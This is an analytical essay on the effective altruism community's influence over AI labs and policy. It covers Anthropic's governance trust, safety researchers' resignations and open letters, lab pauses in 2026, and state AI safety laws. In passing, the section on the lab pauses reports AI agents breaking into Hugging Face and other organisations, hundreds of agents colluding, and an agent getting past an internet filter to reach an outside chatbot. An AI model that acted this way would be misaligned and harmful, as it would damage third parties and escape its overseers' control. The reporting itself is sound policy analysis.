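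If he is right, Anthropic's rules allow the same outcome as OpenAI's crisis. A chief executive who kept the loyalty of the founders and staff could defeat the Trust by a vote, without anyone having to threaten to resign. The Trust would be strongest when the founders disagreed with each other or the staff had lost confidence in them. It would also be useful against outside shareholders who wanted Anthropic to take more risks, since they cannot outvote the Trust or the founders.

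The Trust also looks less like a safety body than it once did. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and in 2025 the trustees added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders the Trust is meant to check, sits on the committee that nominates directors. A listed company would normally need independent members on that committee, but the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from the rule.

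This need not be bad for safety. A drug company's chief executive knows how regulators judge evidence of harm, and trustees from outside effective altruism may be more willing to challenge Anthropic's founders than old friends would be. But the community now influences Anthropic's board mostly through having helped design the Trust.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic's prospectus warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of its shares. The company may give up profit for safety but does not have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two, and at a listed company they need to hold about $2 million of shares. Early backers such as Tallinn could almost certainly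 meet that threshold, but judges give directors a lot of latitude.

### Leaving in protest

OpenAI's staff beat the board because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. The safety researchers who left in 2024 went a few at a time, and the company carried on without them.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that May. Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. It broke up the team instead of addressing the complaint. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks.

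The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that managers listen to complaints when unhappy members of an organisation might leave. But if the people who care most leave first, few remain to complain. San Francisco makes this worse, because a worried researcher can change jobs without moving house. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, his departure ended his dispute with OpenAI's managers over safety without their having to change anything, and it helped a competitor.

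One protest did change a written rule. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign, although he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper, a Bay Area journalist with ties to effective altruism, published the terms in *Vox* that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from their promises. Altman said he had not known about the clause. The order of events makes this a fairly clear case of influence, but the rule was easy for OpenAI to give up and would have been embarrassing to defend.

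The following month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees, 11 of the 13 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Knight (2024), in *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation*, reported it as a call to protect whistleblowers. The signatories wanted companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
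- set up an anonymous way to report worries to the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to punish staff who go public when other channels have failed.

*The Open Letter*, a response from CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, criticised the signatories for dwelling on legal agreements instead of describing the dangers, such as bias, misinformation and loss of control. But staff can't describe the dangers until they can speak freely, so the legal demands had to come first. The weakness of the signatories' letter was that it relied on the companies to agree.

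### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that executives he had heard express this fear in private used milder language with the press. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, though it doesn't show that he is right about AI.

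Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations of this kind, which had mostly happened at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Two current employees then supported some of what Coxon had written, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he wrote this, so the company at least tolerated considerable candour from its senior staff, though it is less clear whether that candour changed anything the company was building.

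### Pacing the Frontier

Bosses joined the largest staff protest, so it was hardly a protest. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

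A launch-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24 per cent) are anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the initiative organisational support, according to Allwork.Space (2026). Hedley and Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, lead Guidelight. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI answered that the world would at some point need to pace AI, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work.

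The letter is poor evidence that staff forced their employers to do anything, because a chief executive signed it too. It also bound nobody, since it called for action by the US government. It was useful because it showed publicly that hundreds of engineers at rival laboratories want a way to stop, which weakens each laboratory's excuse that it has to race because its rivals will. A quarter of the engineers still withheld their names, which suggests they thought signing might hurt them.

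### The claim of a coordinated campaign

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, offers a more suspicious explanation. It presents the letter, the METR and Redwood investigation, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay as steps in a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown. Its main evidence is a list of personal and financial ties.

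Some of the ties to Guidelight are real. The Stanford Review finds that Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a grant adviser, in 2024 and 2025. It also reports that Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley worked at Longview, so that money is not evidence about him.

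The article's case against Adler is weaker. It links him to EA through the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it calls an effective altruist. Crawford is a leading figure in a different movement, which wants faster technological progress. The article also notes that Adler gave money to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic, but this ties him to a company rather than to EA. It omits that Adler and Hedley both used to work at OpenAI, which is the simplest explanation of why they wanted to organise laboratory staff.

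Encode AI has a financial link to the effective altruism community because it gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn is one of the institute's founders and the physicist Max Tegmark is its president, although the article says that Tallinn founded and leads both organizations.

METR and Redwood have extensive ties to effective altruism, and these are not secret. But OpenAI itself invited them to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it could remove non-public information from their report. A planned campaign would have depended on OpenAI's agents breaking into another company and on OpenAI letting the investigators in. The article also says that all of the roughly 1,200 agents colluded in the break-in, whereas METR and Redwood found that about 700 joined it.

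Coxon's account on X was less than a week old and had no followers, but three people, including Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel, reposted his thread within 15 minutes. Somebody may well have told them it was coming, or they could have read the interview with him that *The Wall Street Journal* had published 18 minutes before the thread and gone looking for it. The interview shows that Coxon planned his publicity, as most whistleblowers do. The article contains no evidence that he is an effective altruist or that anyone else decided he should resign.

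Finding so many ties sounds more incriminating than it is, because ties to EA are so common among AI safety charities. Suppose that 90 per cent of these charities would show one even if nobody had planned anything, and that all of them would if somebody had. Finding a tie then multiplies the odds of a plan by:

1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1

A reader who first thought a plan 10 per cent likely should now think it 11 per cent likely. Drafts, messages or instructions connecting the events would be much better evidence, but the article has none.

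It also wrongly describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down. It is right that the same few organisations keep appearing. Encode supported the letter in July, and its lawyer helped spread Coxon's thread in September. That is evidence of a small network that reacts quickly and helps its allies, as most advocacy networks do. Altman and Musk, neither of whom is plausibly an agent of effective altruism, both endorsed Amodei's essay.

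### Why the laboratories paused

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses. The table combines the companies' own accounts, from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), with reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Date made public | What the company stopped | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
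| 18 August | OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The July attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |
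| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Outsiders can't easily check how much work any of these pauses stopped, and a company can present an engineering delay as caution. But stopping training is expensive and shelving a flagship model gives competitors time to catch up, so OpenAI had little reason to invent such a failure.

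The incidents are the best explanation for the pauses. Each pause followed a particular failure, and most covered the kind of work where that failure occurred. For example, Anthropic paused external cyber tests after its models broke out during cyber tests.

Legal risk also gave the companies a reason to pause, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of the incidents. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, and by 30 September the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating both companies, among others. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could have sued over a hidden safety problem. Lawyers would probably have recommended a pause even to managers who did not care about extinction.

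Staff pressure explains less about the pauses. Coxon resigned after the August pauses, so the resignation can't have caused them. The July letter came before them but asked for government tools, which neither company can provide by stopping a training run. Staff presumably had the authority and knowledge to press for the pauses internally, and may have done so, but the public record doesn't show it.

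It is harder to tell what prompted Amodei's essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out four days after Coxon's thread, and its title echoes the July letter. It set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. An essay of that length probably took more than four days to write, and Amodei had signed the letter six weeks earlier, so Coxon may have affected the essay's timing but is unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind. Public opinion was also moving that way. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* cites an Ipsos poll, published in March, in which 66 per cent of American adults agreed on the need to slow AI down.

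Anthropic would take only the first of the three steps alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, filed six weeks after the essay, as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A slowdown that binds everyone would be consistent with this plan, but investors did not buy shares in a company that intended to slow down before its rivals.

The community's earlier arguments probably did more to shape how the companies interpreted the incidents. A company could treat an agent's escape as an ordinary security bug, fix it and carry on. People who had spent years reading about AI systems that deceive their overseers were more likely to see it as the first sign of something worse. Meta, which has comparatively few ties to the community, offers a rough comparison. In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed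 one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Worry about a particular model was evidently enough to delay a release without help from effective altruists. The call for every company to slow down came from Amodei, who had lived with some effective altruists.

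## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

If living in the Bay Area helps the effective altruism community influence any government, it should be California's. Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's two main bills on catastrophic risk from AI, represented San Francisco, so his constituents included AI lab staff, safety researchers and their funders.

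Gavin Newsom vetoed the first of those bills, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, although neither has a cluster of AI laboratories and safety groups comparable to the Bay Area's. Comparing the three states gives a rough idea of how much the community's location mattered.

### How a San Francisco senator took up AI

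In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wiener described how he became interested in AI safety (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). People he trusted, some of whom worked at AI laboratories or had founded start-ups, asked him to talk about it. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where they told him that too much depended on voluntary pledges by the laboratories. He said the first version of SB 1047 came out of those conversations.

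Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, reports that someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office, and a few months later she heard that he had taken her explanation seriously.

Wiener's account is the best evidence that the community's location changed what a government worked on. It is unusually direct, and people who lived in Boston could not easily have invited him to a series of dinners. He did not say how many of the guests were effective altruists or rationalists, though, and he might have taken up AI without them. He had already written California's net neutrality law in 2018, and many legislators wanted to do something about AI after ChatGPT came out. The guests probably had more effect on which AI issue he chose than on whether he took up AI, since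 a senator who came to AI on his own could easily have started with jobs or discrimination.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, traces the relationship back further in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He points out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more homes built, a cause Wiener has championed since at least 2018. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grants may have made Wiener more willing to listen to effective altruists. But he was already known for his work on housing, so they don't show that he adopted his donors' opinions on housing, let alone on AI.

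### Who drafted SB 1047

In 2023 Wiener published an outline of the bill to invite comments. He then asked the Center for AI Safety and the other future co-sponsors to help fill it out, according to Nathan Calvin, the centre's policy counsel, quoted in Pirate Wires' *California’s Controversial AI Bill*. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that promote it and often help write it. The centre is based in San Francisco, and Hendrycks, who runs it, had set up a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Calvin said this was partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help that an ordinary charity can't give.

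Ball says the centre drafted the bill "in all but name", and notes that the centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Calvin describes the centre's role more mildly but agrees that it helped to write the bill. Wiener says his outline was largely consistent with the final bill, which suggests that the centre influenced the details more than the basic idea.

The two other co-sponsors had different origins. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say on AI. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. According to Astral Codex Ten, the progressive group came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who can't afford their own, and somebody made a deal to add it to the same bill.

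Opponents later accused Wiener of working in secret with one side. He replied that he had texted the outline to venture capitalists and technology executives and heard almost nothing back. He also sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, some of whom had told him it looked reasonable. His account fits the explanation in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, that most academics and companies had seen little reason to deal with legislators about AI before SB 1047. The people worried about catastrophe therefore had little competition at first, which matches Belfield's condition that experts do better when they act early. They lost that advantage once the companies started paying attention.

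### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write down how it would prevent "critical harm", such as a very damaging cyberattack or mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

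Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law, because a developer that skipped safety testing could have faced a lawsuit if something went wrong. Ball objected that developers would be responsible for crimes that other people committed with their models. He thought this would gradually eliminate powerful open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

The open-source developers got some changes to the bill. A company can't switch off a copy of its model running on somebody else's computer, so the final bill required a shutdown switch only for models the developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

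### Opponents in the same neighbourhood

Many of the bill's opponents also lived or worked in the Bay Area. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google and Meta sent letters against it. OpenAI also opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. According to Fortune (2024), Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, answered "EA just doing EA things" when somebody listed the groups tied to effective altruism that supported the bill.

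The bill's opponents also had personal access to Newsom. Ron Conway, a technology investor close to him, had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021 and had organised other technology donors. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which was on the losing side, suspects that Newsom was returning favours to people like Conway, but it offers no evidence of what the two men said to each other. Being nearby helped the community to start a bill, but gave it no great advantage over opponents who were also nearby and had known the governor for longer.

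Critics also claimed that SB 1047 would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. This is hard to reconcile with those companies' positions, since only xAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic did so after the legislature had adopted some of its suggestions. The bill also exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model, and few start-ups could afford to spend that much. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of small companies, both owned stakes in OpenAI.

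The case against one of the sponsors was stronger. Hendrycks had co-founded an AI safety company that might have sold services to developers trying to comply with the bill. After Pirate Wires reported on his stake in the company, he announced that he would give it up. Astral Codex Ten puts the stake's value at about $20 million.

### The veto and the polls

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, since small specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

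Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later casts doubt on the first reason. That law is also aimed at developers of the largest models, and most of it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ far more in what they require companies to do than in which companies they cover. Newsom therefore probably cared more about the burden on developers than about dangerous small models, though his message doesn't show whether he was worried about innovation, his donors or both.

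Public opinion alone, without a small network's influence, could in principle explain the bill's progress. Supporters and opponents agreed on neutral wording for a poll, which found Californians in favour by 62 per cent to 25. Wiener recalled support of almost 80 per cent in some polling, and said it was higher among technology workers than among the general public. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, doubted that such polls mean much, because most people have never thought about the subject and will agree that something frightening needs rules.

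Even if the polls were accurate, public support doesn't explain why SB 1047 existed. Wiener says that net neutrality has about 90 per cent support, yet there is still no federal law on it. Popularity made it easier for legislators to vote for SB 1047, but somebody had to propose a law about catastrophic risk and work out what an audit should cover. Public support also did not prevent the veto.

### What survived in SB 53

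On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he had asked experts to help the state write workable rules. Wiener says the group's leaders included two opponents of the bill and one person more sympathetic to it. While the experts worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least disputed parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. He added the rest of SB 53 after the experts' report came out in 2025.

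Newsom chose the experts just after vetoing the community's bill, SB 1047, so their support for disclosure is useful evidence. A rule that companies must publish their safety plans evidently appealed to people who had opposed the bill. It also required much less of the companies than SB 1047 would have, since most of them had already published such plans.

The late amendments weakened SB 53 further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and, for some types of incident, required companies to report only those that cause harm. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty fell from 2 per cent of that revenue to 0.2 per cent.

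Two more laws followed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state approves organisations to assess AI models. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. The table compares all three laws with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Compulsory, with duties set by law | Developer must disclose its own | No new duty |
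| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Shutdown switch | Compulsory | No | No |
| Outside audit | Compulsory every year | No | Voluntary assessments; auditors must register |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Employees protected | No change |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes, but without secure funding | No change |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its whistleblower rule protects people who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law.

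SB 53's rule on safety plans is weaker than it looks, because each company decides what its plan contains. Wiener said that a company without a plan could comply by admitting that it had none, though he expected embarrassment to make this rare. Five months after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. SB 53 was not designed to prevent this, since it relies on disclosure.

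AB 1405 sets standards for auditors. It applies to audits that a state law requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but California doesn't require frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

The objection about large companies is stronger against SB 53 than it was against SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a company that already pays for safety tests benefits if its competitors have to show whether they do the same. But the law puts its lightest duties on smaller developers, so it does little to keep them out of the market. The more likely problem is that large companies now accept such rules because the rules require so little of them.

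The official sponsors of SB 53 included Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, but not the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Fathom, another advocacy group, sponsored SB 813, which several AI safety groups supported. Ramos reported that both of the 2026 laws came from East Bay legislators, Jerry McNerney of Pleasanton and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of Orinda. By then AI had become an ordinary subject for the area's politicians, and it would be hard to trace their interest to anyone's social connections.

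### New York

These laws apply to companies that do business in the state, so a state can regulate OpenAI even if the company is based elsewhere. New York and Illinois therefore had the same legal power over the laboratories as California, where the laboratories are based.

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and had worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, so he needed less persuasion than most legislators. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that he wrote the bill because he thought companies were not keeping the safety promises they had made to the White House in 2023. He sent an early draft to the leading AI companies around October 2024, just after the veto in California.

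But his bill drew on SB 1047. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* described the draft as an attempt to revive some of SB 1047's ideas while answering its critics. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept the rule Newsom had rejected, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

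Encode AI, which gets some of its money from funders tied to the community, was one of the groups behind California's bills and also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act. Other supporters of the act had little to do with the community. Labour groups backed it, and more than 150 parents signed a letter organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether. One poll put support among New Yorkers at 84 per cent.

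The best-documented outside money was spent against the RAISE Act. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, including more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts. The network's Google advertisements against the bill appeared more than six million times. Bores complained that Californian venture capitalists had declined to suggest changes to his draft and then paid for a campaign to defeat it. Much of the Bay Area money that can be traced to Albany went to the bill's opponents.

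In December, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the act's whole text and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December after further negotiation. The drafts from before and after she used California's text are strong evidence that California influenced New York. But that influence may not have made anyone safer. Opponents who wanted a weaker law could point to the one California had already adopted, so SB 53 may have led New York to drop its ban on releasing dangerous models.

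### Illinois

Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must pay for an independent audit every year. Neither of the other two states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 also requires these companies to run an anonymous reporting system for staff and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*.

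Comparing California with Illinois can't show whether a community does better away from the AI companies, because the two states also acted at different times. Illinois legislators had no large AI laboratories threatening to leave and fewer local investors to offend, but they acted almost two years after Newsom's veto, by which time the industry's position had changed. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told WIRED that the company's AI policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

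The Illinois audits are also less demanding than those in SB 1047, which California rejected. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer met duties set by the state, including the duty not to release a model that was too dangerous. Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

Groups involved in the California laws also worked on Illinois's SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says legislators modelled much of the bill on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, supported the Illinois bill, and legislators amended it to address concerns from that group and from Anthropic. According to Rewind 93.5, legislators also made changes for Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. This shows that advocates from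 the California campaign had a say in the Illinois bill, but not who paid for their work there or how the bill would have looked without them.

New York and Illinois passed such laws without a local AI safety community, but both borrowed from California, which has one. The community's location probably mattered most in 2023, when neighbours of a powerful senator helped interest him in catastrophic risk. After that, legislators elsewhere could copy the text. If the community had settled in New York instead, Bores might well have written the first bill, perhaps a year or so later, and California might have copied him.

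The Illinois law may also create work for the community's evaluators. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, said lawmakers were comfortable requiring audits because small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could carry them out. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but few have tested an AI model for dangerous abilities, which evaluators in Berkeley have done for years. Those evaluators would still have to pass the law's conflict-of-interest screening, and their ties to the AI laboratories could make that difficult.

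## Washington and the campaign against effective altruism

A state senator can easily go to a dinner in San Francisco, but Congress and the federal agencies are on the other side of the country. To reach federal officials, the effective altruism community has mostly paid for people to live and work in Washington, with much of the money coming from San Francisco. In September 2026 the Trump administration began to use the movement's Californian image against it.

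### Fellows in congressional offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

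The arrangement is legal. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the agencies, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, saw a conflict of interest in fellows writing laws that might affect their funder. Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies included the grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, and a seat on Anthropic's board, held at the time by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy.

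Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, test applicants for belief in long-term risks or steer fellows to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview. People with that interest may be more likely to apply anyway. Effective altruism's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, by which time the programme had more than 85 fellows and alumni.

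Horizon has placed fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That shows the programme leads to careers in government, but its applicants presumably wanted such careers already.

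The *EA Survey 2024* and its predecessors show that Washington's share of effective altruists has also risen, apart from a spike in 2015, and by 2024 it was two-thirds of the Bay Area's. Elsey and Moss suggest this may reflect a turn towards policy work.

### Federal decisions

It is much harder to find a federal decision that a fellow changed. The offices that answered Politico said senators made their own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows. One senator's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.

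The most suggestive case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in August 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, and Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. But many Republicans who worry about China's military want the same limits, so Banks could have arrived at the idea without the fellow.

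The evidence is better for the think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million in two grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and $15.5 million in spring 2023 to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and then took over RAND. In October 2023, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week.

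As head of RAND, Matheny had reason to exaggerate its influence to his own staff, and "informed" could mean very little. Still, he knew roughly when the order was coming, so RAND was evidently close to the people drafting it. This is probably the strongest claim that organisations with money from the community affected a federal decision. But the effect did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

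Access to Congress has not produced a law requiring AI companies to get a licence. By April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He testified to a Senate panel that September, and Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

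Hardly any of this depended on the community living in the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy could have made the same grants from New York, and CSET is based in Washington, so its researchers could walk to meetings that someone in Berkeley would have had to fly to.

### AI money in the midterms

Fellowships cost little compared with elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't donate to candidates), started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. The network planned to punish candidates who wanted strict AI rules and reward those who did not, as a cryptocurrency super PAC had done in 2024.

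Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress, one from each party. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, which had to agree not to spend the money on elections. Reuters had reported an Anthropic donation of $20 million in July 2026. Whether this counts as the effective altruism community's money depends mostly on whether one considers Anthropic part of that community.

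| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on primaries | $27 million | about $23 million |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | about $15 million for him |

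The figure for Leading the Future's spending on primaries comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The figure for Public First is the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent on primaries, minus Leading the Future's share.

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he still lost the Democratic primary in June. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million. On either count, Public First spent most of its primary money on Bores. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without gaining a friendlier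 vote in Congress.

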